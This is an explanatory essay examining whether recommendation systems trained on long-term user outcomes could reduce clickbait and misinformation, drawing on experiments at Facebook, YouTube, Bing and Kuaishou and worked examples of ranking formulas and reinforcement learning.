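# Can recommenders trained on long-term outcomes reduce clickbait and misinformation?

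## What is the claim, and how do platforms choose what to show?

A recommendation system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each person sees, out of far more than anyone could look at. Such systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Most of them rank items largely by how likely the person is to respond to each one soon, for example by clicking, liking, replying or watching to the end. A common complaint is that this rewards clickbait and false news. If a headline tricks people into clicking, a system that ranks by clicks will show it to more people.

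In February 2024, Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta described a recommender in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that treats a user's history of actions as one long sequence, much as a language model treats text. In a short statement on broader impact after the conclusions, they wrote that this design could let a system "attribute users' long term outcomes to short-term decisions". This, they suggested, could make content that does not serve users' long-term goals less common, "including clickbaits and fake news", and bring platforms' incentives closer to what users value.

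This is a conjecture, and the paper's experiments do not test it. In its live trials, Meta compared the new model with the old one on a main engagement event and a main consumption event. Neither measures whether people came back more often in the following months, or whether their feeds held less clickbait. The statement also does not define "outcome". It might mean a return visit next month, a good answer in a satisfaction survey, or a better-informed user, and one of these can improve without the others.

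### How a feed is put together

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest platform to describe because it publishes its code. Its documentation, released in May, explains how X assembles the "For You" feed each time a user opens it (X, 2026).

The system first gathers candidate posts. It keeps recent posts in memory and takes those from accounts the user follows. For posts from other accounts, one neural network turns the user and their recent actions into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This gives a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the fuller code that X released in August 2026. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

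Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in the user's history and a candidate post and estimates the probability of each action the user might take on the post. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions. Most are positive, such as replying or reposting, but four are negative: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty predictions.

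A formula then turns the predictions into one number per post. People in the industry call it the value model, and in its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁·P₁(u, i) + w₂·P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, each P is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action.

X then lowers the scores of second and later posts by the same author, and multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts, applies a separate set of visibility rules to remove spam, gore and similar content, and shows the user 35 posts.

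Other platforms work in much the same way. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had done so before, but that the design was standard. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, also describes the core of a ranking algorithm as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of additional terms. The Czech portal Seznam.cz combines predicted click rate and predicted reading time using a power rather than a sum.

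The weights matter a good deal. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the ones in X's August release. In the example below, two posts are about the same celebrity. One is a teaser ("You won't guess what she said next"), and the other states plainly what happened. The weights are X's, but the probabilities are invented, and most of the actions are left out.

| Action | Weight | Teaser: probability | Teaser: points | Plain post: probability | Plain post: points |
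|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the post | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| **Score** | | | **0.114** | | **0.087** |

The teaser ranks higher, even though the plain post gets twice as many likes and copied links and half as many complaints. The teaser's lead comes almost entirely from people opening it.

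Reports have a weight of −234, but they lower a post's score less than that number suggests. Antipov explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so a small weight on reports would have almost no effect.

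X also keeps changing the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, put the weight of a like at 0.708 in early December 2026, a click at 0.274 and "not interested" at −55.72. If those three replace the August weights and the other two stay the same, the teaser scores 0.055 and the plain post 0.070, which reverses their order even though the posts and their readers haven't changed. So a platform can already push teasers down without a long-term model, if it knows which weights to change and its predictions reflect readers' annoyance.

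### Clickbait and misinformation

Clickbait is content whose headline or thumbnail withholds or exaggerates something to win a click that the content doesn't justify. The two criteria come from Facebook, where a team sorted headlines by whether they left out information that readers need to understand what the article is about, and whether they exaggerated the article and so created misleading expectations (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*). *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025), a study from Seznam.cz, describes the mechanism as a "curiosity gap", in which the headline tells people enough to make them curious but too little to satisfy them.

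Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who shares it knows that. Clickbait is defined by whether the content delivers what was promised, so an item can be either one without being the other.

Facebook's own examples show that clickbait can be accurate or misleading. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" is bait, but the article may accurately report who tripped. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" is bait and also misleading, because the article's actual point is that eating too many apples a day is bad for you. An article with a sober headline that wrongly states that a politician took a bribe is misinformation without clickbait, since the headline leaves out no key detail and accurately describes the article. A reader who dislikes that politician may finish the article, like it, share it and feel well served, and none of those actions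 would reveal that the claim is false.

Software that detects clickbait usually judges only the title, as the model at Seznam.cz does, and a title cannot show whether the article is worth reading. Blahut and colleagues found that readers left some of the articles whose titles their model marked as clickbait almost at once, while other articles with marked titles held their interest. Only the first kind is clickbait by the definition above. A system that learned from what happens after the click could in principle tell the two apart, which is a point in favour of the Meta group's idea.

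### What a score for each impression leaves out

Engagement is an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share, or time spent watching. Retention is whether and how often users come back, which platforms usually measure as daily or monthly active users. Unlike engagement, retention isn't tied to a particular item.

*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that platform leaders treat engagement as a means to retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more retention. Platforms rank by engagement because, in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds stay more active over the long run than people with roughly chronological feeds.

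Platforms already pursue long-term outcomes, but mostly outside the ranking itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can have an objective. The highest level is company-wide goals such as daily active users. The second is team goals, which the company checks over six to twelve months against a random group of users who did not get the team's changes. The third is the measures the company uses to decide whether to launch a new feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest is the value model, which ranks the items. Retention is a goal at the upper levels, while the value model mostly uses predicted clicks, likes and replies. The Meta conjecture is about adding the long-term outcome to the value model, where it would affect each choice of what to show.

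The obstacle is credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later outcome. Suppose someone opens an app twice a day and sees 35 posts each time, or 2,100 posts in a month. The next month they open it once a day. Something in the feed may have put them off, or they may have started a new job. If the feed was to blame, the cause could be one infuriating post, two hundred slightly disappointing ones, or a general sameness that no single post created. The platform can't tell from the drop in visits alone which of these happened, or which of the 2,100 posts contributed.

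Ordinary rankers make separate predictions for each impression, meaning each showing of an item to a user. The model draws on the user's past, often a great deal of it, but predicts only what the user will do with that item. The item's score therefore leaves out any effect it has on the user's next visit. X also scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets X reuse them.

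One could add the missing term. Cunningham calls it the item's "retentiveness", the causal contribution that seeing the item makes to the user's long-term retention. Write R(u, i) for the change in the number of visits that user u will make over the next month because the system showed item i, and v for what a visit is worth to the platform. Then

long-term score(u, i) = score(u, i) + v·R(u, i)

In the earlier example of the two posts scored with the August weights, assigning 5 points to each visit could change the ranking. If seeing the teaser leads to one fewer visit per hundred people, and seeing the plain post has no effect on visits, the teaser's score drops from 0.114 to 0.064, below the plain post's. An effect this small is enough to reverse the order, but it is very hard to detect.

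The weights in the ordinary formula reflect some long-term information. Participants in the workshop reported that actions which take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or saving an item for later, tend to matter more for retention than a quick tap, and a platform can weight them accordingly. But every action of the same kind gets the same weight, so a click that ends in disappointment counts for 0.4, just as a click that leads to an hour of happy reading does, unless another prediction distinguishes them.

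### What would have to be true

The conjecture holds only if four conditions are all met.

Training on long-term outcomes can reduce bad content only if that content lowers some later outcome that the platform records. There is a good argument that clickbait does. Engagement captures only immediate appeal, which Cunningham compares to selling apples by their looks alone. Shops would fill with beautiful apples that have no taste, and people who ate enough of them would stop buying. The argument is weaker for false claims, because readers may never find out that the claims are false. Cunningham expects misinformation to hurt retention because it is untrue, but treats it as a special case because it so often supports the reader's political prejudices. The conjecture could therefore be right about clickbait and wrong about fake news, even though the Meta statement mentions them together.

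The model must also be able to estimate retentiveness, which nobody can observe directly because the same person cannot both see a post and not see it. Records of past behaviour are plentiful but can mislead. If heavy users scroll further and so see more clickbait, clickbait will correlate with loyalty in the records even if it doesn't cause it. Experiments avoid this problem, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that using them to estimate even the few weights in a value model takes many large, long-running trials, so platforms can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Estimating retentiveness for every pair of user and item is far more ambitious.

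The result also depends on which outcome the platform chooses. The Meta statement refers to users' long-term goals, but the outcome platforms record at scale is whether users return. According to Cunningham, material such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics often draws engagement and keeps people coming back, and platforms that demote it often lose some retention. A system that assigned credit for return visits perfectly would show more of this material. Better credit assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the system more effective at reaching whatever target the platform has set.

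Finally, the claim depends on creators and platforms responding as hoped. Creators watch what the feed rewards, so if that changes from clicks to return visits, a publisher might write better articles, or might turn to cliffhangers and daily outrage, which also bring people back. The platform would have to accept fewer clicks now for a gain that may take months to appear, but Cunningham notes that individual teams often work to short-term engagement targets, mainly because those are easier to measure.

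## Does clickbait cost a platform its users in the long run?

A platform can test whether clickbait changes users' later behaviour by showing more of it to one random group than to another and following both for months. Facebook and YouTube have each run roughly this kind of test, and in both, low-quality content raised activity in the first weeks and lowered it later. The known effects are small, though, and most of the figures come from leaked documents, books and company statements rather than published studies.

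### Facebook without its clickbait penalty

Facebook lowers the ranking of posts that do badly on its quality signals, which are scores that don't depend on who is viewing the post. One signal detects clickbait headlines, which Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that users had specifically asked to see less often. Another detects links to "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. AdExchanger reported that when Facebook began demoting links to ad-heavy sites, it warned low-quality publishers to expect less traffic.

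By 2019 Facebook was keeping a random group of users, called the "minimum integrity holdout", on a feed with fewer of these penalties. Of the penalties Facebook switched off, those for clickbait and ad farms made the biggest difference, according to Cunningham and colleagues. After one month, people in the holdout were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than other users.

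The one-month figure comes from a leaked 2019 internal document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the later drop was, so it could be a tenth of a percent or several percent. Facebook also switched off several penalties at once, so some of the loss may be due to low-quality material other than clickbait.

Other tests at Facebook support the same conclusion. The company demotes engagement bait, copied content, links to ad farms, and titles that withhold or exaggerate information. Cunningham writes that experiments confirmed that demotion raised long-run retention in most of these cases. This is the most direct statement available about whether people come back, rather than how much they view, but Cunningham gives no numbers.

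Why would the effect change direction? People click on the extra bait immediately, but they give up on an app slowly. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a write-up of a workshop with experimenters from 15 online platforms, put a rough number on the delay. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the loss builds up at that pace (half after one month, three quarters after two), then

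change in activity after t months ≈ g − L·(1 − 2^(−t))

where g is the immediate gain from the extra clicks and L is the eventual loss from people visiting less. Suppose that removing the penalties adds 1.4% to activity immediately and eventually costs 2%. Activity would be up 1.1% after one week and 0.4% after one month. It would be back to where it started after seven or eight weeks, and 0.6% down in the long run. These inputs are invented, and chosen so that the one-month result matches Facebook's. With effects like these, a company that tests for a week or two would conclude that its clickbait penalty was costing it activity.

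### YouTube's tabloid videos

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its recommendation system, has described the results twice. In a book by the investor John Doerr, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, he reported that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In a 2021 post for YouTube, he wrote that demoting "salacious or tabloid-type content" had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

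Both accounts probably describe the same test, but neither makes clear how quickly the demotion made up for the watch time it lost at first. If the 0.5% gain is an average over the whole period, watch time in the later weeks must have been up by nearly 0.9% to offset the early loss. If it is the gain at the end of the period, YouTube had gained little or no watch time overall by then.

This result calls for caution. Tabloid videos aren't always clickbait, since a trashy video can deliver what its title promises, and watch time isn't the same as retention. Goodrow also published the 2021 figure without a sample size or margin of error, in answer to critics who thought YouTube profited from conspiracy videos and similar material. The company had an interest in showing that restraint was good for business. Still, a publicist wouldn't have added the early loss, and it fits what happened at Facebook.

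### From clicks to watch time

YouTube made its best-known move against clickbait three years earlier, in March 2012, when it stopped choosing suggestions by the number of clicks videos received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel.

Goodrow described the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). A user who wanted footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in a living room talking about the punch. Still looking for the fight, the user would try another video, and perhaps several more. The system counted each of these views as a success, so clickbait was credited for the first click and also led to further clicks.

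YouTube switched its target from views to watch time, and wrote that it would favour videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". This was a modest step towards judging a recommendation by what happens later, although it covered only the current session.

Views fell by about 20% in one day. According to Goodrow, just as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose significantly. YouTube reported that people also clicked less and watched more in a test on search results later that year.

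Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, a news report from the time, said that views had been falling since January and that total time on the site had also fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. That 17% increase doesn't make up for a 20% drop in views, so total watching time would be about 7% lower. This is hard to reconcile with YouTube's statement that watch time rose immediately, unless Softpedia and YouTube were counting different things.

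The change to suggestions also applied to the whole site, so there was no comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Goodrow's 2021 post, describe the change as a case where clicks fell and retention rose in the long run. But the post contains no retention figure, and Goodrow said in 2015 that visitor numbers had held steady. If that is right, YouTube lost a fifth of its views without losing visitors, so many of those views had not been bringing people back.

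Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported critics' complaint that watch time rewarded outlandish videos. YouTube was by then working on new measures of quality.

### Notifications and bad search results

Two further tests concern content that isn't clickbait but disappoints people in a similar way.

Trivial notifications can draw people to an app for nothing. In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group, according to a post by Meta's analytics team that Sigerson and colleagues cite. The post, whose title included the phrase "less is more", was the company's own account of its success.

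The test with the fullest published account took place at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes how Microsoft deliberately gave some users worse results for 47 days in early 2011. About half of the 2.2 million people in the test got the normal ranking, and the rest got an older, less accurate one. For example, someone in the second group who searched for "yahoo email" saw the Yahoo home page first, followed by two barely relevant pages.

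On the first day, people with the worse results averaged 3.66 searches per session, against 3.57 for the others, because they had to rephrase their queries to find what they wanted. Their number of sessions per person also rose for three days, but then began to fall, and after almost two weeks the drop was statistically significant. Over the whole test, they used Bing on 4.500 days on average, 0.3% fewer than the others' 4.515.

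They kept using Bing but a little less often, since the time between a person's first and last day of use was about the same in both groups. The average understates how much bad results put people off, because many users hardly noticed the change. Nearly every query had a change somewhere in its top ten results, but for many queries the first three, which people mostly look at, stayed the same.

Bing's users and the YouTube viewer searching for the fight both did more because they hadn't found what they came for. A system that counts actions would have recorded the extra activity as success. A fall in visits is a better sign of trouble, but at Bing, detecting one took a very large test.

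### Ranking by engagement still keeps people coming back

Several platforms have given random groups of users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of one ranked by engagement. Those users spent less time on the platform or saw fewer posts. If ranking by engagement favours clickbait, and clickbait drives people away, one might have expected them to use the platform more.

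| Platform and year | Length of test | Effect of the chronological feed | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent down 3% and still falling | Leaked internal document |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% on average | Guess and colleagues, 2023 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% on average | Guess and colleagues, 2023 |
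| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Bandy and Lazovich, 2022 |

Engagement ranking increases retention less than it increases time spent. Cunningham estimates that it raises daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long run, and time spent by 10% or more. The true effects are probably larger, because people given a chronological feed in these tests still have friends on the ranked feed. If everyone switched to a chronological feed, those friends would post and reply less too.

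But the normal feed in these tests also used quality signals and rules to keep posts varied, and some of its advantage may come from those rather than from engagement ranking. Facebook's 2018 test separates these effects better, because the chronological feed kept the company's quality and variety rules. Time spent still fell, which suggests that ranking by predicted engagement accounts for some of the normal feed's advantage. The test lasted only ten days, though, and Facebook didn't report the effect on daily users.

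The same complication explains a surprising result from 2020, when engagement ranking seemed at first sight to protect people from bad content. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in July 2023 that a chronological feed increased the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Their tests were among the studies of the US election listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. On Twitter, people with a chronological feed saw "marginally abusive" posts about 8% more often.

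Cunningham and colleagues point out that in all of these cases the ranked feed also used quality signals, which the chronological feed lost at least in part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the posts available to a user come from untrustworthy sources, so a chronological feed contains 10%. Ranking by engagement alone would raise the share to 12%, because these posts attract clicks. The platform then demotes untrustworthy sources, which lowers the share to 6%. The chronological feed would then have two thirds more untrustworthy content than the platform's normal feed, even though engagement ranking made the problem worse. So the 2020 result doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, though it does suggest that the quality signals had a considerable effect.

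How can engagement ranking keep people coming back if the most clickable content so often disappoints them? Cunningham sketches a small model in which both things are true. Each headline promises the reader something worth s. Honest publishers deliver it, and dishonest ones deliver nothing. Readers can't tell which is which, but they learn how often headlines of each kind let them down, and they click more when they expect more. Dishonest publishers choose the promises that get the most clicks. If one kind of promise did better than the rest, they would all crowd into it until readers became wary. In the end, every promise that dishonest publishers use is worth the same to readers on average. Call this value κ. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest publishers,

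s × (share of headlines promising s that are honest) = κ

so the honest share is κ/s, and it shrinks as the promise grows. Let κ be 2. A headline that promises 1 is always honest, because no dishonest publisher would bother with it, and it is worth 1. A headline that promises 4 is honest half the time and is worth 2 on average. One that promises 8 is honest a quarter of the time, and is also worth 2.

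In this model, ranking by clicks serves people better than a feed in no particular order, because it replaces dull headlines worth 1 with exciting ones worth 2. But most of the headlines it shows them are false. If the platform could remove the false ones, the remaining exciting headlines would be worth 4 or 8. A platform that wants people to return would therefore rank by engagement and also penalise clickbait, as Facebook and YouTube do. The model assumes that a false headline disappoints the reader, which fits clickbait better than misinformation.

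### How often do short and long tests disagree?

Despite the cases from Facebook, YouTube and Bing, people who run short tests for a living don't think such tests are generally misleading. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe saw little reason to worry about sign reversals, where a change helps in the short run but hurts in the long run, or the reverse.

Some published evidence suggests that short experiments usually point in the same direction as longer ones. Netflix researchers found that in 95% of 200 experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have been the same after two months. A group at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The Bing test doesn't contradict this finding, because its early rise in sessions wasn't statistically significant. However, effects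 often change in size. When Pinterest added badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

Participants said reversals are more common in three areas: changes to content quality or relevance, including penalties for clickbait; games that get more money from players but then lose them; and some pricing experiments. So a platform can rely on short tests for most of its decisions and still get clickbait wrong. The Netflix figure gives little reassurance about clickbait, because two months may be too short. Facebook's holdout group was still ahead after one month and could have fallen behind at any point in the following 23 months.

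The evidence for this exception is thin. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, mostly for two weeks or less, and the only public reversals over content quality are the few cases above. The 2026 workshop paper adds little independent evidence on clickbait, since it takes the Facebook holdout and the YouTube demotion from the earlier workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and the two papers share four authors.

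The public cases are also not a fair sample. Workshop participants thought that published work overstates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. Companies also have a reason to publicise reversals in which good behaviour turned out to benefit them. A platform that demoted clickbait and lost users would have little reason to write a blog post about it. This is less of a concern for the Facebook holdout, because the company didn't choose to release the results.

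Stopping experiments early can also hide cases where the long-term effect is the opposite of the short-term one. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end experiments early when the results look very good or very bad. If a penalty on clickbait causes a large drop in clicks in its first week, the team may cancel it before any benefit can appear. Some platforms may therefore have dropped penalties that would have helped them in the long run.

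Clickbait probably does reduce user activity on platforms. Facebook's holdout, Cunningham's account of its other experiments and the Bing test all suggest this, and no public test of a clickbait penalty shows a lasting loss. But the measured effects are fractions of a percent and took weeks or months to appear, while engagement ranking as a whole increases daily users by 1% to 9%. The platforms also got these gains from hand-designed penalties. A recommender trained on long-term outcomes would have to learn the same pattern from data, in a feed where those penalties have already removed much of the clickbait.

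## How does reinforcement learning credit a recommendation with what happens later?

Reinforcement learning could in principle learn from data the kind of clickbait penalty that Facebook and YouTube wrote by hand. In this branch of machine learning, a program repeatedly takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and it gradually learns which actions bring the most total reward, including reward that arrives later. Go programs learned this way to sacrifice a few stones in order to win the game many moves later. A recommender might likewise learn to give up a click today to get several next month.

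### Recommendation as a series of decisions

Engineers first describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model with five parts. The state, s, is the information the system currently has about the user, usually their profile and recent actions. The action, a, is the item the system shows. The reward, r, is a number for how the user responds, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The transition is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the item shown. For example, a user may be more likely to close the app after three disappointing videos. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

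"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything from the past that matters. If someone has slowly grown tired of clickbait over six months, and the state holds only their last hundred actions, the system cannot account for the change.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the system chooses an item in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return from step t is the sum of all rewards from then on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

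Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is 0, the system counts only the immediate response and is an ordinary engagement ranker, while if γ is 1, it counts a click next year as much as a click now. The weight of a later click also depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, a click a month from now has about 4% of its full weight. If a step is a short video, a click thirty videos later has the same weight, though the user may get there within half an hour.

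Waiting a year to add up a return would be impractical. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, offers a shortcut. Let Q(s, a) be the return that the system can expect if it shows item a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the items a′ that the system could show there, and E is the average over the states that might come next. In words, an item is worth what it earns now plus the discounted value of the situation in which it leaves the user.

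A system can therefore learn after a single step by comparing its estimate for the current state with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state, then adjusting the current estimate towards that sum. An item that tends to leave people in states from which they soon quit loses value, even if the system never follows anyone for a year. But if a disappointed user and a delighted one look the same in the data for the next state, the system assigns clickbait and a good article the same future value.

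### An app that shows one item a day

Suppose that an app shows each user one item a day and earns a reward of 1 for a click. After each day the user either comes back the next day or leaves for good. Of the people who see a clickbait item, 30% click and 90% come back. Of those who see a solid item, 20% click and 95% come back. If the app shows the same kind of item every day, the Bellman equation gives the value V of a user:

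V = click rate + γ × return rate × V, so V = click rate / (1 − γ × return rate)

| Discount factor γ | Value with clickbait | Value with solid items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 0.95 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 2.75 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

With no discounting, the solid item scores higher. Its users stay for 20 days on average and click 4 times, while users who get clickbait stay for 10 days and click 3 times. At γ = 0.9 clickbait scores higher, because the solid item's extra clicks come late and are heavily discounted. The order switches near γ = 0.95, so two engineers training on the same data for long-term outcomes could get opposite rankings by choosing slightly different discount factors.

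Even with no discounting (γ = 1), the solid item can lose to clickbait. If 92% of its users come back each day, they stay for 12.5 days on average and click 2.5 times. That is longer than users stay with clickbait, but not long enough to make up for clicking less often. Because users click on clickbait 50% more often, the solid item has to cut the share of users who leave each day by more than a third, from 10% to below 6.7%, to win.

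If the app counted visits instead of clicks, it would value a user at 12.5 with solid items and 10 with clickbait, and solid items would win at any γ above 0. A system that adds up clicks can still favour clickbait even if it looks years ahead.

The learner also has to detect a small difference. Suppose the app now shows clickbait every day and tries a solid item once, with γ at 1. The expected total is 0.20 + 0.95 × 3.00 = 3.05 clicks, against 3.00 if it shows only clickbait. The learner has to detect that difference of 0.05 clicks among users who stay for anything from a day to more than a month.

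### Learning from an older system's records

Some systems adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each item. The REINFORCE algorithm, a common choice, changes the model's parameters after each recommendation in the direction

Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The first factor is the return that followed the recommendation. The second is the change that would make the system more likely to show the same item in the same state. The algorithm therefore makes each past choice more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, choices with poor returns end up less likely. The average of these changes over many recommendations is the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest.

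This form of credit assignment is crude because each recommendation gets credit for everything that happens after it, including events it had nothing to do with. Over millions of users, the effects of unrelated events should largely cancel out.

Looking ahead can make the clickbait problem worse, however, if the reward is badly chosen. Suppose the YouTube viewer looking for the fight clicks on three more videos after the misleading one. If the reward is 1 per click and γ is 0.9, the misleading video gets a credit of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. A video that showed the fight, after which the viewer left happy, gets 1. An ordinary click ranker would have scored the two clicks equally.

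A further difficulty is that platforms mostly train on records that an older policy produced, which is known as off-policy learning. Those records contain plenty of outcomes for the items that the older policy liked to show, and few for the rest. The standard remedy is to multiply each example by an importance weight

w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β is the older policy, also called the behaviour policy. If the new policy would show an item 10% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, each recorded showing counts ten times.

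*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without weights, the learner came to show each item in proportion to its points times how often the old policy had shown it, which works out at 4.5% each for the best and worst items and more for those in between. With weights, it learned to show the best item every time. An engagement ranker's records are similarly skewed towards whatever it already showed most often, which may well include clickbait.

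If the old policy almost never showed an item, the item's weight is very large, and one lucky click can distort the whole model. If the old policy never showed it, there is no record to reweight. The problem grows with the length of the sequence, because a full correction also multiplies the weights of all the later recommendations. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is 1,024. A system therefore learns less from old records when it tries to assign credit further ahead. Engineers usually cap the weights and leave out most of the later factors, which makes the estimates steadier but somewhat wrong.

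### YouTube and Kuaishou

Chen and colleagues built their method into one of YouTube's candidate generators, which gather videos for the ranking model. The method credited each recommendation with what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours.

In live tests lasting several days, adding importance weights nearly tripled the share of recommendations that were not among the old model's most frequent choices. The change in viewing time was not statistically significant, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took to mean that users were enjoying themselves more. YouTube's experience in 2012 suggests a less favorable interpretation, since watching more videos in about the same time means spending slightly less time on each.

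A second correction accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. The plain method tends to put nearly all the probability on the single best video. The new version multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos the system draws (here 16) and π is the video's current probability. This makes the update 16 times as large for a video with a tiny probability and almost zero for one that is already likely to appear, which leaves room for others. The correction raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%. Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 lowered viewing time by 0.52%.

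*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these figures can't simply be added up, because each improved version became the comparison for the next. The figures also don't show that looking ahead helps. In every test, the old and new versions used the same reward over the same 4 to 10 hours, so the gains came from better use of old records, not from looking further ahead.

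*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares a longer time horizon with a shorter one. Its method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of each video if the user clicks on it. It then multiplies each value by the probability of that click and adds the results to get the value of the page. The system therefore doesn't have to learn a separate value for every possible page.

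The first test used a simulation that comes close to modelling clickbait. The simulated users could see an item's topic before choosing it, but not its quality, and 14 of the 20 topics were mostly poor. Each user began with 200 units of time. An item from the worst topic used up about seven units, while an item from the best topic used up less than one, so good items made sessions longer. A recommender with γ at 0 chose items with an average quality of −0.54, hardly better than the −0.59 from choosing at random. With γ at 1, average quality rose to between −0.49 and −0.31, depending on how the recommender trained and assembled its pages, and engagement per session rose by 1% to 5%.

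So reinforcement learning can train a recommender to avoid items that attract people and then disappoint them. The simulation made this easy because the recommender had direct access to each item's quality and poor quality always shortened the session, neither of which is true on a real platform.

YouTube then ran SlateQ for three weeks on the home pages of a small share of users. The system used predicted engagement over both current and later visits, up to a fixed number of days, instead of immediate engagement alone. For visits at times t₁ and t₂, it multiplied the later reward by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where c sets the time scale, so a video got more credit for bringing someone back the next day than the next week. Of the older designs, this comes closest to what the Meta group had in mind. Sessions had more engagement time than in the control group, but Ie and colleagues gave no figures on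 how often people came back or on the quality of what they watched. They also noted that very long horizons, such as a user's whole lifetime on the platform, are often a problem for any reinforcement-learning method.

In 2023 researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, published RLUR, a system that aims to improve retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), also from Kuaishou, describes it briefly. RLUR adjusts the weights in the value model. Because information about retention is sparse and arrives late, it also learns from hand-designed rewards that come sooner. It can lower the weight on clicks for a given user, but it still gives a disappointing click the same weight as any other.

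### Systems that look ahead to the end of the session

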